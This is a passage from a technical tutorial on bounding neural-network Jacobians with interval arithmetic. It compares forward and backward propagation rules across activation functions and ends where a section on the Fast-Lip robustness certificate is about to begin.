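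Leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small constant $\alpha$ instead of replacing them with zero. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues give the slope as 1 if the pre-activation cannot be negative, $\alpha$ if it cannot be positive, and anywhere in $[\alpha,1]$ if both signs are possible. *Universal Smoothness via Bernstein Polynomials* (2026) proposes BerLU, an activation function that replaces the kink with a short stretch on which the slope rises linearly from $\alpha$ to 1. Its slope never decreases, so the slopes at the two endpoints of the pre-activation interval again give the range.

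A positive $\alpha$ helps to preserve signs. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an unstable leaky ReLU neuron turns an incoming derivative interval of $[1,2]$ into $[0.1,2]$, which is still positive, where ReLU would give $[0,2]$. Replacing both ReLU layers of the small network with leaky ones changes its slope intervals to $[0.1,1]$ and 1 in each hidden layer. The forward rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1} \in [-2.9,\,-1.1], \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_2} \in [0.11,\,2.9].$$

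With ReLU, the second interval was $[0,3]$, which showed only that raising $x_2$ never lowers the output. In the leaky network, raising $x_2$ always raises the output.

An activation function's convexity can depend on a parameter. The exponential linear unit (ELU) returns $z$ for positive $z$ and $\alpha(e^z-1)$ otherwise. With $\alpha = 1$, it is convex because its slope rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. With $\alpha = 2$, it is no longer convex, since the slope rises towards 2 as $z$ approaches zero from below and drops to 1 for positive $z$. On $[-1,1]$, the slopes at the endpoints are then 0.74 and 1, so taking them as the bounds gives an upper bound of 1 when it should be 2.

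### Sigmoid, tanh and arctan

Sigmoid, tanh and arctan are steepest at zero and flatten out symmetrically on both sides. Their slope depends only on the distance from zero, and it shrinks as that distance grows. The largest slope therefore occurs at the point of the interval nearest to zero, and the smallest at the point farthest from it. Zhang and colleagues write this as three cases:

$$[\underline s, \overline s] = \begin{cases} [\sigma'(\underline z),\; \sigma'(\overline z)] & \text{if } \overline z \le 0,\\ [\sigma'(\overline z),\; \sigma'(\underline z)] & \text{if } \underline z \ge 0,\\ [\sigma'(\max\{-\underline z, \overline z\}),\; \sigma'(0)] & \text{if } \underline z \le 0 \le \overline z. \end{cases}$$

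Only an interval that reaches across zero needs a slope from somewhere other than its two endpoints.

On $[-1,2]$, the sigmoid's derivative ranges over $[0.105, 0.25]$. Its maximum is at 0, and its minimum is at 2, the endpoint farther from zero. Evaluating the derivative only at the endpoints gives 0.197 at $-1$ and 0.105 at 2, so the resulting interval, $[0.105, 0.197]$, excludes the maximum.

The error also makes the bound on the neuron's total change wrong. If the slope never exceeded 0.197, the neuron's value could rise by at most $3 \times 0.197 = 0.59$ between $-1$ and 2, but it rises by 0.61, from 0.269 to 0.881. The correct upper bound on the slope, 0.25, allows a rise of up to 0.75.

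The endpoint shortcut fails worse on the hard sigmoid. One version of this function is 0 below $-2$, 1 above 2, and a straight line of slope 0.25 in between. On $[-3,3]$ both endpoint slopes are zero, so the shortcut would wrongly imply that the neuron's output is constant over the whole interval. The three cases give the correct range, $[0, 0.25]$.

Smooth activation functions also differ from ReLU in how their slope intervals depend on the size of the box. An unstable ReLU neuron has slope interval $[0,1]$ no matter how little its pre-activation varies around zero. A sigmoid neuron's slope interval shrinks towards a single number as its pre-activation interval shrinks. But it has nonzero width whenever the pre-activation interval does, so a sigmoid network never has the constant Jacobian that a ReLU network has when no neuron is unstable.

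### GELU and SiLU

The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) and the sigmoid-weighted linear unit (SiLU, also called Swish) look like a smoothed ReLU with a shallow dip to the left of zero. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that SiLU has a minimum of about $-0.28$ near $z = -1.28$. Its slope is negative to the left of that point. Zhang and colleagues assume that slopes lie between 0 and some constant, and write that this covers all common activation functions, but GELU and SiLU violate the assumption.

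IBP on the neuron values also needs a correction. On $[-2,0]$, SiLU equals $-0.24$ and 0 at the endpoints but falls to a minimum of $-0.28$ between them. The bounds must therefore include SiLU's value at its minimum point whenever the interval contains that point.

For the slopes, we need the turning points. GELU has slope $g(z) = \Phi(z) + z\varphi(z)$. The derivative of $\Phi$ is $\varphi$, and the derivative of $\varphi$ is $-z\varphi$, so

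$$g'(z) = 2\varphi(z) - z^2\varphi(z) = \varphi(z)\,(2 - z^2).$$

Since $\varphi$ is always positive, the slope rises between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$ and falls everywhere else. Its largest value is $g(\sqrt2) \approx 1.1289$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the symmetry $g(-z) = 1 - g(z)$ to get the smallest value, $1 - 1.1289 = -0.1289$, at $-\sqrt2$. The bounds on the slope over an interval are the smallest and largest values of $g$ at the endpoints and at any of $\pm\sqrt2$ inside the interval.

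SiLU works the same way, but the turning points of its derivative have no simple formula. They solve $z = -\log\frac{z-2}{z+2}$, which gives about $\pm2.4$. A program doesn't need their exact positions if it uses 1.1 as the upper end of the derivative range whenever the input interval contains or comes close to 2.4, and $-0.1$ as the lower end whenever it contains or comes close to $-2.4$. These bounds are safe because the derivative's true extremes are about 1.0998 and $-0.0998$.

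These constants are easy to get wrong. *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) and *Universal Smoothness via Bernstein Polynomials* both state that GELU's slope never exceeds 1.084 in absolute value, but the slope at $\sqrt2$ is larger. *CertViT* (2023), which certifies transformer-based image classifiers, reads the maximum off a graph as 1.12, which is also slightly too small. Its method multiplies this constant into the bound for each layer that uses GELU, so over twelve such layers the correct product would be about 10% larger. Such products are usually so loose that the certified conclusions probably still hold, but the calculation does not prove them. *Aggregation Buffer* (2025) rounds up to 1.13, which is a valid upper bound.

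The constant also depends on which function the software computes. *LipsFormer* (2023) gives 1.0998 for GELU, using the approximation $z\,S(1.702z)$. This approximation is SiLU with its input multiplied by 1.702 and its output divided by 1.702. The two factors cancel in the derivative, so the approximation has the same derivative range as SiLU. The figure is correct for a network that uses the approximation but unsound for one that uses exact GELU.

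### Products with a negative slope

GELU and SiLU neurons whose slope can be negative need all four endpoint products. Suppose a GELU neuron's pre-activation lies in $[-2,0]$. The slope is $-0.085$ at $-2$ and 0.5 at 0, and the turning point $-\sqrt2$ lies between them, so the slope interval is $[-0.129, 0.5]$. Let the incoming derivative lie in $[-6,1]$. The four products are

$$-0.129 \times (-6) = 0.77, \quad -0.129 \times 1 = -0.13, \quad 0.5 \times (-6) = -3, \quad 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5,$$

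and the result is $[-3, 0.77]$. The two-product step would put the upper bound at 0.5, because it misses the case where a negative slope meets a negative derivative.

A slope range that extends below zero can also make the derivative's sign uncertain. With the same neuron, an incoming derivative in $[1,6]$ becomes $[-0.77, 3]$. An unstable ReLU would give $[0,6]$, which is wider but still rules out negative values.

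Many GELU and SiLU neurons cannot have a negative slope anywhere in the input set. GELU's slope is positive when the pre-activation is above about $-0.75$, and SiLU's when it is above about $-1.28$. A program can check the lower bound $\underline z$ on each neuron's pre-activation and compute four products only where a negative slope is possible. The dip below zero is also shallow, and slopes change gradually. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) shows that GELU's second derivative lies between about $-0.11$ and 0.80, so its slope varies by at most 0.08 when the pre-activation varies by 0.1.

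### Splitting an activation into two nondecreasing parts

In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a verification method that bounds neuron values and assumes nondecreasing activation functions. To extend it to non-monotone activations such as GELU and SiLU, they rewrite the network, expressing the activation as a difference of two nondecreasing functions, $\sigma = \sigma_+ - \sigma_-$. This is the Jordan decomposition from classical analysis, and it works for every function whose slope is bounded on each finite interval.

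The construction collects the rises and the falls separately. With $(\sigma')^+ = \max(\sigma',0)$ and $(\sigma')^- = \max(-\sigma',0)$,

$$\sigma_+(z) = \sigma(0) + \int_0^z (\sigma'(t))^+\,dt, \qquad \sigma_-(z) = \int_0^z (\sigma'(t))^-\,dt .$$

Both integrands are nonnegative, so both functions are nondecreasing, and their difference is $\sigma$. Each neuron becomes two neurons with the same pre-activation, one for each function. The next layer's weight matrix changes from $W$ to $[W, -W]$, which performs the subtraction, so the new network computes the same function as the original.

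Li and colleagues use the split for neuron values, but it also works with the forward rule. The slopes of $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are $(\sigma')^+$ and $(\sigma')^-$, both nonnegative, so two products per neuron are again enough. Bounding the two parts separately may give a looser result, a drawback Li and colleagues acknowledge for their own bounds.

The GELU neuron on $[-2,0]$ shows why. Its rising part has slopes in $[0, 0.5]$ and its falling part has slopes in $[0, 0.129]$. For the incoming derivative in $[-6,1]$, the forward rule gives $[-3, 0.5]$ for the rising part and $[-0.77, 0.13]$ for the falling part. Subtracting them gives

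$$[-3,\,0.5] - [-0.77,\,0.13] = [-3.13,\; 1.27],$$

while the four products gave $[-3, 0.77]$. The upper bound of 1.27 needs both parts to have a positive slope at once, but at any given pre-activation the function is either rising or falling. It also needs the incoming derivative to be 1 for one part and $-6$ for the other. This is dependency loss between the two copies of the neuron.

The same problem loosens bounds on neuron values. On $[-2,0]$, GELU lies in $[-0.17, 0]$. Its rising part also lies in $[-0.17, 0]$ and its falling part in $[-0.12, 0]$, so subtracting the second interval from the first gives $[-0.17, 0.12]$, which includes positive values that GELU never takes there.

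The split offers little benefit for bounding a Jacobian. Four products on the original neuron give the exact range when the slope and incoming derivative vary independently, so the split cannot give tighter bounds. Both methods need four multiplications per entry, which the split divides evenly between its two parts. The split's advantage is that existing software for nondecreasing activations can run unmodified on the rewritten network.

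### Where ReLU has no derivative

At an input where some ReLU neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero, the network may have no ordinary Jacobian. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* instead uses the Clarke Jacobian, which is a set of matrices. At a point $x$, this set contains the limits of the network's Jacobians along sequences of points that approach $x$ and at which the network is differentiable, together with every weighted average of those limits. Where the network is smooth, the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian.

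The derivative of a single ReLU tends to 0 as the input approaches zero from the left and to 1 from the right. The weighted averages of these two limits fill the interval $[0,1]$, which is also the slope interval of an unstable neuron. The soundness proof for the forward rule holds for any slope in a neuron's interval, so the rule already covers every slope that the kink can contribute.

More generally, if $L$ and $U$ bound the Jacobian at every point near $x$ where the network is differentiable, they also bound the whole Clarke Jacobian at $x$, whatever method produced the bounds. This is because limits and weighted averages preserve the inequalities $L_{ij} \le J_{ij} \le U_{ij}$.

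Multiplying slopes through the layers can produce more matrices than the Clarke Jacobian contains. For example, the function $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$ equals $x$, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. At $x = 0$, both neurons have pre-activation zero, and the chain rule gives $s_1 + s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their slopes. If each slope can take any value in $[0,1]$, the result is the interval $[0,2]$, which is loose but contains the correct derivative. Automatic differentiation that sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0 returns 0 here instead of 1.

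### Max-pooling

Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which return the largest value in each group of neighbouring neurons. Such a layer compares several neurons, so it has no slope interval of its own. Liu and colleagues encode it with ReLUs through the identity

$$\max(u, v) = \max(0,\, u - v) + v .$$

If $u$ is larger, the ReLU adds $u - v$ to $v$; otherwise it adds nothing. Applying the identity repeatedly gives the maximum of a larger group, so the maximum of four values is the maximum of two pairwise maxima. In a network of plain layers, $v$ must also pass through the ReLU unchanged. It does if it comes from an earlier ReLU, because it then cannot be negative. Otherwise two neurons can carry it, since $v = \max(0,v) - \max(0,-v)$.

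The encoding is exact, but interval arithmetic loses precision on it because $v$ appears twice. Suppose either $u$ or $v$ could be larger, and both have derivatives in $[1,2]$ with respect to some input. The derivative of $u - v$ then lies in $[-1,1]$, the unstable ReLU leaves that interval unchanged, and adding the derivative of $v$ gives $[0,3]$. The true derivative of the maximum lies in $[1,2]$, because it is the derivative of $u$ or $v$, or a weighted average of the two at a tie.

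A program can get this tighter result by treating max-pooling directly. For each input coordinate, it takes the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound on the derivative among the neurons that could be the maximum. It can leave out any neuron whose upper bound on its value is below another neuron's lower bound, because that neuron can't be the maximum. If only one neuron remains, the program uses its derivative bounds unchanged.

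## The backward rule on the same network, and how the two compare

The forward rule starts at the input and bounds the derivatives of each hidden neuron with respect to the input, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. The backward rule computes the same product starting from the output weights. It bounds the derivatives of the output with respect to the last hidden layer, then each earlier layer, and finally the input. Both orders give the same Jacobian at a single point, but their interval bounds can differ. The amount of work can also differ, sometimes by a factor of several hundred.

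### The recursion

Let $B_l(x)$ hold the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the values $a_l$ of layer $l$, with one row for each output and one column for each neuron. Let $\hat B_l(x)$ hold the derivatives with respect to the pre-activations $z_l$. The output layer is linear, so $B_{H-1} = W_H$. From there the chain rule gives

$$\hat B_l = B_l\, D_l, \qquad B_{l-1} = \hat B_l\, W_l, \qquad J = B_0 .$$

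Each slope now multiplies a column instead of a row. For nondecreasing activations the choice of slope works as before, and so does the splitting of the weights by sign:

$$\underline{\hat B}_l = \underline B_l^{\,+}\,\underline D_l + \underline B_l^{\,-}\,\overline D_l, \qquad \overline{\hat B}_l = \overline B_l^{\,+}\,\overline D_l + \overline B_l^{\,-}\,\underline D_l,$$

$$\underline B_{l-1} = \underline{\hat B}_l\, W_l^+ + \overline{\hat B}_l\, W_l^-, \qquad \overline B_{l-1} = \overline{\hat B}_l\, W_l^+ + \underline{\hat B}_l\, W_l^- .$$

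In code, with `s_lo` and `s_hi` now multiplying column by column:

```
L, U = W_H, W_H
for l = H-1 down to 1:
    L, U = s_lo max(L,0) + s_hi min(L,0),
           s_hi max(U,0) + s_lo min(U,0)
    L, U = L W⁺ + U W⁻,   U W⁺ + L W⁻
return L, U
```

The soundness proof is the earlier induction with rows and columns exchanged. It starts at layer $H-1$, where both bounds equal $W_H$, and runs down to layer 0.

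Each intermediate matrix $B_l$ is useful in itself because it is the Jacobian of the tail network after layer $l$. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* encloses this Jacobian in an interval matrix of the same shape.

### Forward and reverse automatic differentiation

Automatic differentiation software can use the same two orders. Its forward mode multiplies the layers' Jacobians from right to left, starting at the input, and its reverse mode multiplies them from left to right. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in training, is a special case of reverse mode.

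*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) compares the costs of forward and reverse mode when all layers have width $d$ except at one end of the network. With a fixed number of inputs and $d$ outputs, the cost grows as $d^2$ in forward mode and $d^3$ in reverse mode. With $d$ inputs and a fixed number of outputs, these rates are swapped. Most learning problems have many inputs and a single number as output, so reverse mode is the usual choice.

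For ordinary derivatives cost and memory are the only considerations, because matrix multiplication is associative: $(AB)C = A(BC)$. Interval matrices don't obey this law.

### The small network from the output side

The small network has output weights $(1, -1)$. In each hidden layer the first neuron has slope interval $[0,1]$ and the second has slope 1. Scaling the output weights by the slopes of layer 2 gives

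$$\hat B_2 \in \big([0,1],\; -1\big).$$

Multiplying by $W_2$ adds the two entries for the first neuron of layer 1. For the second neuron it subtracts the first entry from the second:

$$B_1 \in \big([0,1] - 1,\;\; -1 - [0,1]\big) = \big([-1,0],\; [-2,-1]\big).$$

The slope interval of the first neuron leaves $[-1,0]$ unchanged, so $\hat B_1$ has the same bounds. Multiplying by $W_1$ takes the sum of the two entries for $x_1$ and their difference for $x_2$:

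$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1} \in [-1,0] + [-2,-1] = [-3,-1], \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_2} \in [-1,0] - [-2,-1] = [0,2].$$

The forward rule gave $[-3,-1]$ and $[0,3]$. The second bound has improved, and $[0,2]$ is exactly the range that free slopes allow.

To see why, write $a$ and $b$ again for the uncertain slopes in layers 1 and 2. The two rules evaluate the same polynomial in different forms:

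$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_2} = \underbrace{b(a+1) - (a-1)}_{\text{forward}} = \underbrace{a(b-1) + (b+1)}_{\text{backward}} .$$

In the forward version, $a$ occurs in two terms, one that grows with $a$ and one that shrinks, which loosened the upper bound to 3. In the backward version, $b$ also occurs in two terms, but both grow with $b$. They each reach their maximum at $b = 1$ and their minimum at $b = 0$, so the repetition doesn't loosen the bounds.

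For $x_1$, the repetition loosens the bounds in both versions. The backward rule evaluates $a(b-1) - (b+1)$. The first term increases with $b$ and the second decreases, so the lower bound of $-3$ needs $b = 0$ in the first term and $b = 1$ in the second.

### Which slopes repeat

In any network, the forward rule's expression for an entry of the Jacobian contains each slope of the last hidden layer once. A slope in layer $l$ occurs $n_{l+1} \cdots n_{H-1}$ times, where $n_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$, because each later layer copies it into all its neurons. The backward rule reverses this, so each slope of the first hidden layer occurs once and a slope in layer $l$ occurs $n_1 \cdots n_{l-1}$ times.

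With two hidden layers, the forward rule is therefore exact for free slopes if every slope in the first hidden layer is known, and the backward rule is exact if every slope in the second is known. Changing one bias of the small network is enough to produce either case.

Raising the first bias of layer 2 from 1 to 5 changes that neuron's pre-activation bounds to $[0,6]$, so it is always active. The backward rule then computes $W_3 W_2 = (0, -2)$ before any interval enters the calculation, and it returns the exact gradient $(-2, 2)$. The forward rule returns the bounds $[-3,-1]$ and $[1,3]$ for the two partial derivatives. If instead the first bias of layer 1 rises from 0 to 2, the only unstable neuron left is in layer 2. The forward rule then returns exactly $-2$ for the first partial derivative, while the backward rule returns $[-3,-1]$.

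Transposing the product also exchanges the two results. Since

$$J^T = W_1^T\, D_1\, W_2^T\, D_2\, W_3^T,$$

the forward rule on the transposed product performs the same operations as the backward rule on the original. This product belongs to a real network with one input $t$ in $[-1,1]$ and two outputs. Its first hidden layer has pre-activations $t$ and $1-t$. If the outputs of that layer are $v_1$ and $v_2$, the second has pre-activations $v_1 + v_2 - 1$ and $v_2 - v_1 + 1$. The network returns the sum and the difference of that layer's outputs. IBP again finds the first neuron of each hidden layer unstable and the second active.

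| Network | Forward rule | Backward rule | Free slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $[-3,-1]$, $[0,3]$ | $[-3,-1]$, $[0,2]$ | $[-2,-1]$, $[0,2]$ |
| First bias of layer 2 set to 5 | $[-3,-1]$, $[1,3]$ | $-2$, $2$ | $-2$, $2$ |
| First bias of layer 1 set to 2 | $-2$, $[0,2]$ | $[-3,-1]$, $[0,2]$ | $-2$, $[0,2]$ |
| Transposed | $[-3,-1]$, $[0,2]$ | $[-3,-1]$, $[0,3]$ | $[-2,-1]$, $[0,2]$ |

Judging by the second row of the table, the forward rule can also be improved with little extra computation by first multiplying any two constant matrices that are adjacent in the product. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) does this to bound a constant matrix times a network's Jacobian. It multiplies the matrix into the output weights and bounds the Jacobian of the resulting network, a step known as eliding the last layer. This gives tighter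 bounds than multiplying afterwards.

### Combining the two results

Both rules are sound, so the true derivative lies in both intervals and therefore in their overlap. On the original small network, the overlap is the same as the backward interval. In general, it can be tighter than either interval.

Kosheleva, Kreinovich and colleagues, in *Computing the Cube of an Interval Matrix Is NP-Hard*, give a small example of this, in which only one entry is uncertain:

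$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & [0,1]\\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

They compute the cube of $A$ in both groupings and compare the results with the exact ranges.

| Entry of the cube | $A(AA)$ | $(AA)A$ | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | $[1,2]$ | $[0,3]$ | $[1,2]$ |
| Top right | $[-1,3]$ | $[-1,3]$ | $[0,2]$ |
| Bottom left | $[1,2]$ | $[1,2]$ | $[1,2]$ |
| Bottom right | $[-3,0]$ | $[-2,-1]$ | $[-2,-1]$ |

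Each grouping is tighter in one entry. Their overlap gives the exact range in three of the four entries, but the top right entry stays loose.

Other groupings are possible. Starting in the middle of the small network, with $D_2 W_2 D_1$, gives the bounds $[-3,0]$ and $[0,3]$, which are worse than those from either rule because both uncertain slopes now repeat.

No efficient choice of grouping can be exact for every network, unless P = NP. Kosheleva and colleagues use a known result that it is NP-hard to find the range of $x^T M y$ for a given matrix $M$ when all entries of $x$ and $y$ vary freely over $[-1,1]$. A ReLU network with two hidden layers can encode this problem. Writing each $x_i$ as $2s_i - 1$ and each $y_j$ as $2t_j - 1$, where $s_i$ and $t_j$ are slopes in $[0,1]$, turns $x^T M y$ into a weighted sum of products $s_i t_j$, single slopes and a constant. The unstable neurons supply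 the slopes, and one always-active neuron in each hidden layer supplies the terms that lack a slope from that layer. So even a single entry of the Jacobian is NP-hard to bound exactly over free slopes once there are two hidden layers, although a single pass is enough with one.

### Counting the cost

At layer $l$, the forward rule keeps an interval for each of $n_l \times n_0$ derivatives, where $n_0$ is the number of inputs. The backward rule keeps $n_H \times n_l$ intervals, where $n_H$ is the number of outputs. Multiplying by the weight matrix $W_l$ takes $n_l\, n_{l-1}\, n_0$ multiplications in the forward direction and $n_l\, n_{l-1}\, n_H$ in the backward direction, so the forward rule takes $n_0 / n_H$ times as many at every layer.

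CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 numbers per image and ten classes, so the forward rule does $3072/10 \approx 307$ times as much work as the backward rule on a CIFAR-10 classifier. If only one output matters, the backward rule can start from that output's row of $W_H$, and the ratio rises to 3,072.

The factor of 307 assumes that both programs compute a product at every layer. The forward rule can skip its first product, which only multiplies by the identity, and the backward rule can skip its own by starting with $W_H$. This saves the forward rule more work, because the first layer of an image classifier is usually the largest. For the ten-layer network that Zhang and colleagues timed, with hidden layers that narrow from 2,048 neurons to 128, the ratio falls to about 175.

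The backward rule needs far less memory on this network. The forward rule's largest matrix has $2048 \times 3072$ entries, or about 6.3 million intervals. The backward rule never holds more than the 30,720 intervals of the final Jacobian, plus one slope interval for each of the 7,808 hidden neurons. It has to store those slopes because IBP must reach the last hidden layer before the backward pass can begin. The forward rule can run alongside IBP and discard each layer's slopes after use. It can also save memory by processing a few input coordinates at a time, though the total work stays the same.

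Storing each interval as a centre and a half-width speeds up both rules. If an interval matrix has centre $C$ and half-width $R$, its product with a constant matrix $W$ has centre $CW$ and half-width $R\,|W|$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. This gives the same bounds as splitting $W$ by sign, with two matrix products instead of four. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022), which bounds gradients during training, uses this form and puts its total computation at the equivalent of four forward passes through the network. That figure probably comes from two products per layer for IBP and two for the backward pass.

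### When the forward rule is the better choice

The forward rule takes less computation than the backward rule when a network has fewer inputs than outputs. For example, an image generator that turns 10 numbers into 3,072 pixel values has the classifier's input and output sizes swapped, so the backward rule takes about 307 times as much computation as the forward rule. The forward rule also takes little computation for the derivative in a single direction $v$ in the input space, since it can start from the column $v$ alone.

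The forward rule has another advantage when there are few inputs. It bounds the derivatives of a layer's pre-activations before it uses that layer's slopes, so the derivatives can help to determine the slopes. In the small network, it bounds the derivatives of the first pre-activation of layer 2 within $[-1,0]$ for $x_1$ and $[1,2]$ for $x_2$. That pre-activation never rises with $x_1$ and always rises with $x_2$, so its maximum over the box is zero, at the corner $(-1,1)$. The IBP upper bound was 2.

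The neuron is therefore inactive throughout the box, and with its slope set to zero, the rest of the forward pass gives the exact ranges, $[-2,-1]$ and $[0,1]$. Evaluating the neuron's pre-activation at one corner shows that it stays inactive, which the earlier linear relaxation could not show. A backward pass alone leaves no chance to make this check first, because its first step needs the neuron's slope.

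This helps less with hundreds of inputs, because few neurons will have a derivative of known sign in every coordinate. One can still fix the coordinates whose sign is known and run IBP over the others. The method also needs the large matrices that make the forward rule computationally demanding for images.

### Measured comparisons

Weng and colleagues derive Fast-Lip for a three-layer network by working from the input side. For speed, they recommend working from the output side instead, because a classifier has far fewer outputs than inputs, which makes the intermediate matrix smaller. The direction also affects the bounds, so two correct implementations of Fast-Lip can certify different amounts of robustness for the same network.

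In 2018, Zhang and colleagues timed both directions of their algorithm RecurJac, which tightens the plain recursion by reusing bounds from layers it has already processed. On the ten-layer CIFAR network, computing one local Lipschitz constant in the backward direction took 10.5 seconds on a single CPU core. A forward version took an hour, or about 340 times as long, which is close to the ratio of inputs to outputs. A second forward version, which starts its intermediate bounds after the first layer to save memory, took five hours.

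The forward versions sometimes gave slightly tighter bounds, for instance on a five-layer tanh network for handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues still prefer the backward direction for image classifiers because it is faster.

They attribute the tighter bounds to depth. Pre-activation bounds loosen from layer to layer, so a forward computation starts with the slopes that are known best, and its bounds on the derivatives of the first few layers should be tight. Depth alone doesn't fully explain the difference, since both directions eventually use every slope interval. The number of times each slope is repeated may explain the rest. In the plain rules, the forward order repeats the early slopes, whose intervals are narrow, and the backward order repeats the late ones, whose intervals are wide. The forward order has no such advantage on the small network, because the uncertain slopes there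 have the same interval $[0,1]$ in both layers.

Direct comparisons like these seem to be rare, and later methods mostly use one direction or the other. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* starts from the identity matrix and multiplies from right to left, as the forward rule does. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* works backward through the network's computational graph, which records which operation feeds which. Much as training software does, it adds the derivative calculation to that graph. Existing tools for bounding neuron values can then bound the derivatives as well, including in networks that are not a plain sequence of layers.

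## Fast-Lip: from gradient bounds to a robustness certificate

A small, carefully chosen change to an image can make a classifier give a wrong answer, even if a person cannot see the change. Bounds on the gradient can rule this out for every change below a certain size. Fast-Lip, the algorithm that Weng and colleagues built on the forward rule, computes such a size for ReLU networks.

### The margin certificate

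A classifier computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Let $c$ be the class it predicts at an input $x_0$, and let $j$ be another class. The margin between them is $g(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$. The classifier does not predict $j$ at any input where $g$ is positive.

Suppose that within distance $R$ of $x_0$ the margin changes by at most $L$ times the distance between any two points. From here on $L$ is this single number, an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant. For a perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $R$, the margin is then at least $g(x_0) - L\,\|\delta\|$, so the prediction cannot switch to $j$ if

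$$\|\delta\| < \min\!\left(R,\; \frac{g(x_0)}{L}\right).$$

The formula includes $R$ because $L$ is only valid inside the input set. With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest of these values over all $j \ne c$.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove this result for differentiable classifiers and extend it to ReLU networks. They credit an earlier version to Hein and Andriushchenko, who in 2017 derived a closed-form bound for networks with one hidden layer and softplus activations. Weng and colleagues estimate $L$ by sampling gradients around $x_0$ and extrapolating to the largest norm with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The resulting score, CLEVER, is only an estimate, since samples can miss a steep stretch like the ramp in the first section. Fast-Lip replaces the sampled estimate of $L$ with a sound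 upper bound.

The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier confidently wrong at $x_0$ remains wrong throughout the certified region.

### From entries to a norm

The value of $L$ depends on how we measure the perturbation. The maximum norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any coordinate, the 1-norm $\|\delta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes, and the 2-norm is the ordinary Euclidean length. For a perturbation measured in the $p$-norm, Hölder's inequality gives

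$$|\nabla g \cdot \delta| \;\le\; \|\nabla g\|_q\, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The $q$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm. The maximum norm and the 1-norm are dual to each other, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. For example, if the margin is linear and every coordinate can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation moves each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin. The margin then drops by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives, which is the 1-norm of the gradient.

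On a convex input set, the local Lipschitz constant of $g$ equals the largest value of $\|\nabla g\|_q$. To bound it, let $[l_k, u_k]$ be the interval for the derivative of $g$ with respect to input $k$, and keep the larger absolute value:

$$m_k = \max(|l_k|, |u_k|), \qquad L = \|m\|_q .$$

No gradient in the input set has an entry larger in absolute value than $m_k$, so no gradient has a larger norm than $m$.

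Bounding the gradient of the margin directly is better than bounding the gradients of the two scores separately and subtracting, because it avoids dependency loss between the scores. Fast-Lip bounds the margin's gradient directly by replacing the output weights with the difference of the two classes' rows. For example, a neuron with weight 3 in one row and 2 in the other enters the calculation with weight 1.

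### The certificate on the small network

The small network's output can serve as a margin if one class's score is the first neuron of layer 2 plus 5 and the other's is the second neuron of layer 2. At the centre of the box the scores are 5 and 3, so the margin is 2. The box has radius $R = 1$ in the maximum norm, and $L$ is the sum of the two largest absolute derivatives.

| Gradient bounds | $\partial g/\partial x_1$ | $\partial g/\partial x_2$ | $L$ | Certified radius |
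|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward rule | $[-3,-1]$ | $[0,3]$ | 6 | 0.33 |
| Backward rule | $[-3,-1]$ | $[0,2]$ | 5 | 0.40 |
| Exact range of each entry | $[-2,-1]$ | $[0,1]$ | 3 | 0.67 |
| Gradients that occur | $-2$ or $-1$ | $0$ or $1$ | 2 | 1 |

A radius of 1 is the best possible, because the margin falls to zero at the corner $(1,-1)$. Even the exact range of each gradient entry certifies a radius of only $2/3$, because the two entries reach their largest absolute values under different activation patterns. The gradient is $(-2,0)$ when the first neuron of layer 1 is on and $(-1,1)$ when it is off, so no input has a gradient whose entries have absolute values 2 and 1.

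The size of this last gap depends on the norm. For Euclidean perturbations, the exact ranges give $L = \sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ and a radius of 0.89, while the true constant is again 2. For 1-norm perturbations there is no gap, because the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of the gradient, and we can maximize over the inputs and the entries in either order.

A larger input radius $R$ raises the cap on the certified radius but makes more neurons unstable, which increases $L$. On a box of radius $R$ around the centre, IBP bounds the pre-activation of the first neuron of layer 2 by $4R - 2$. At $R = 0.5$ that neuron is inactive, $L$ falls from 6 to 3, and the forward rule certifies 0.5 instead of 0.33. The linear relaxation that Fast-Lip uses gives the tighter bound $3R - 2$. $R$ can then rise to $2/3$ before the neuron becomes unstable, which raises the certified radius to 0.67.

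Bounding the output directly does equally well here. On a box of radius $R$, IBP bounds the margin below by $2 - 4R$, which certifies a radius of 0.5. The linear relaxation gives a lower bound of $2 - 3R$, which certifies a radius of 0.67.

### How Fast-Lip works

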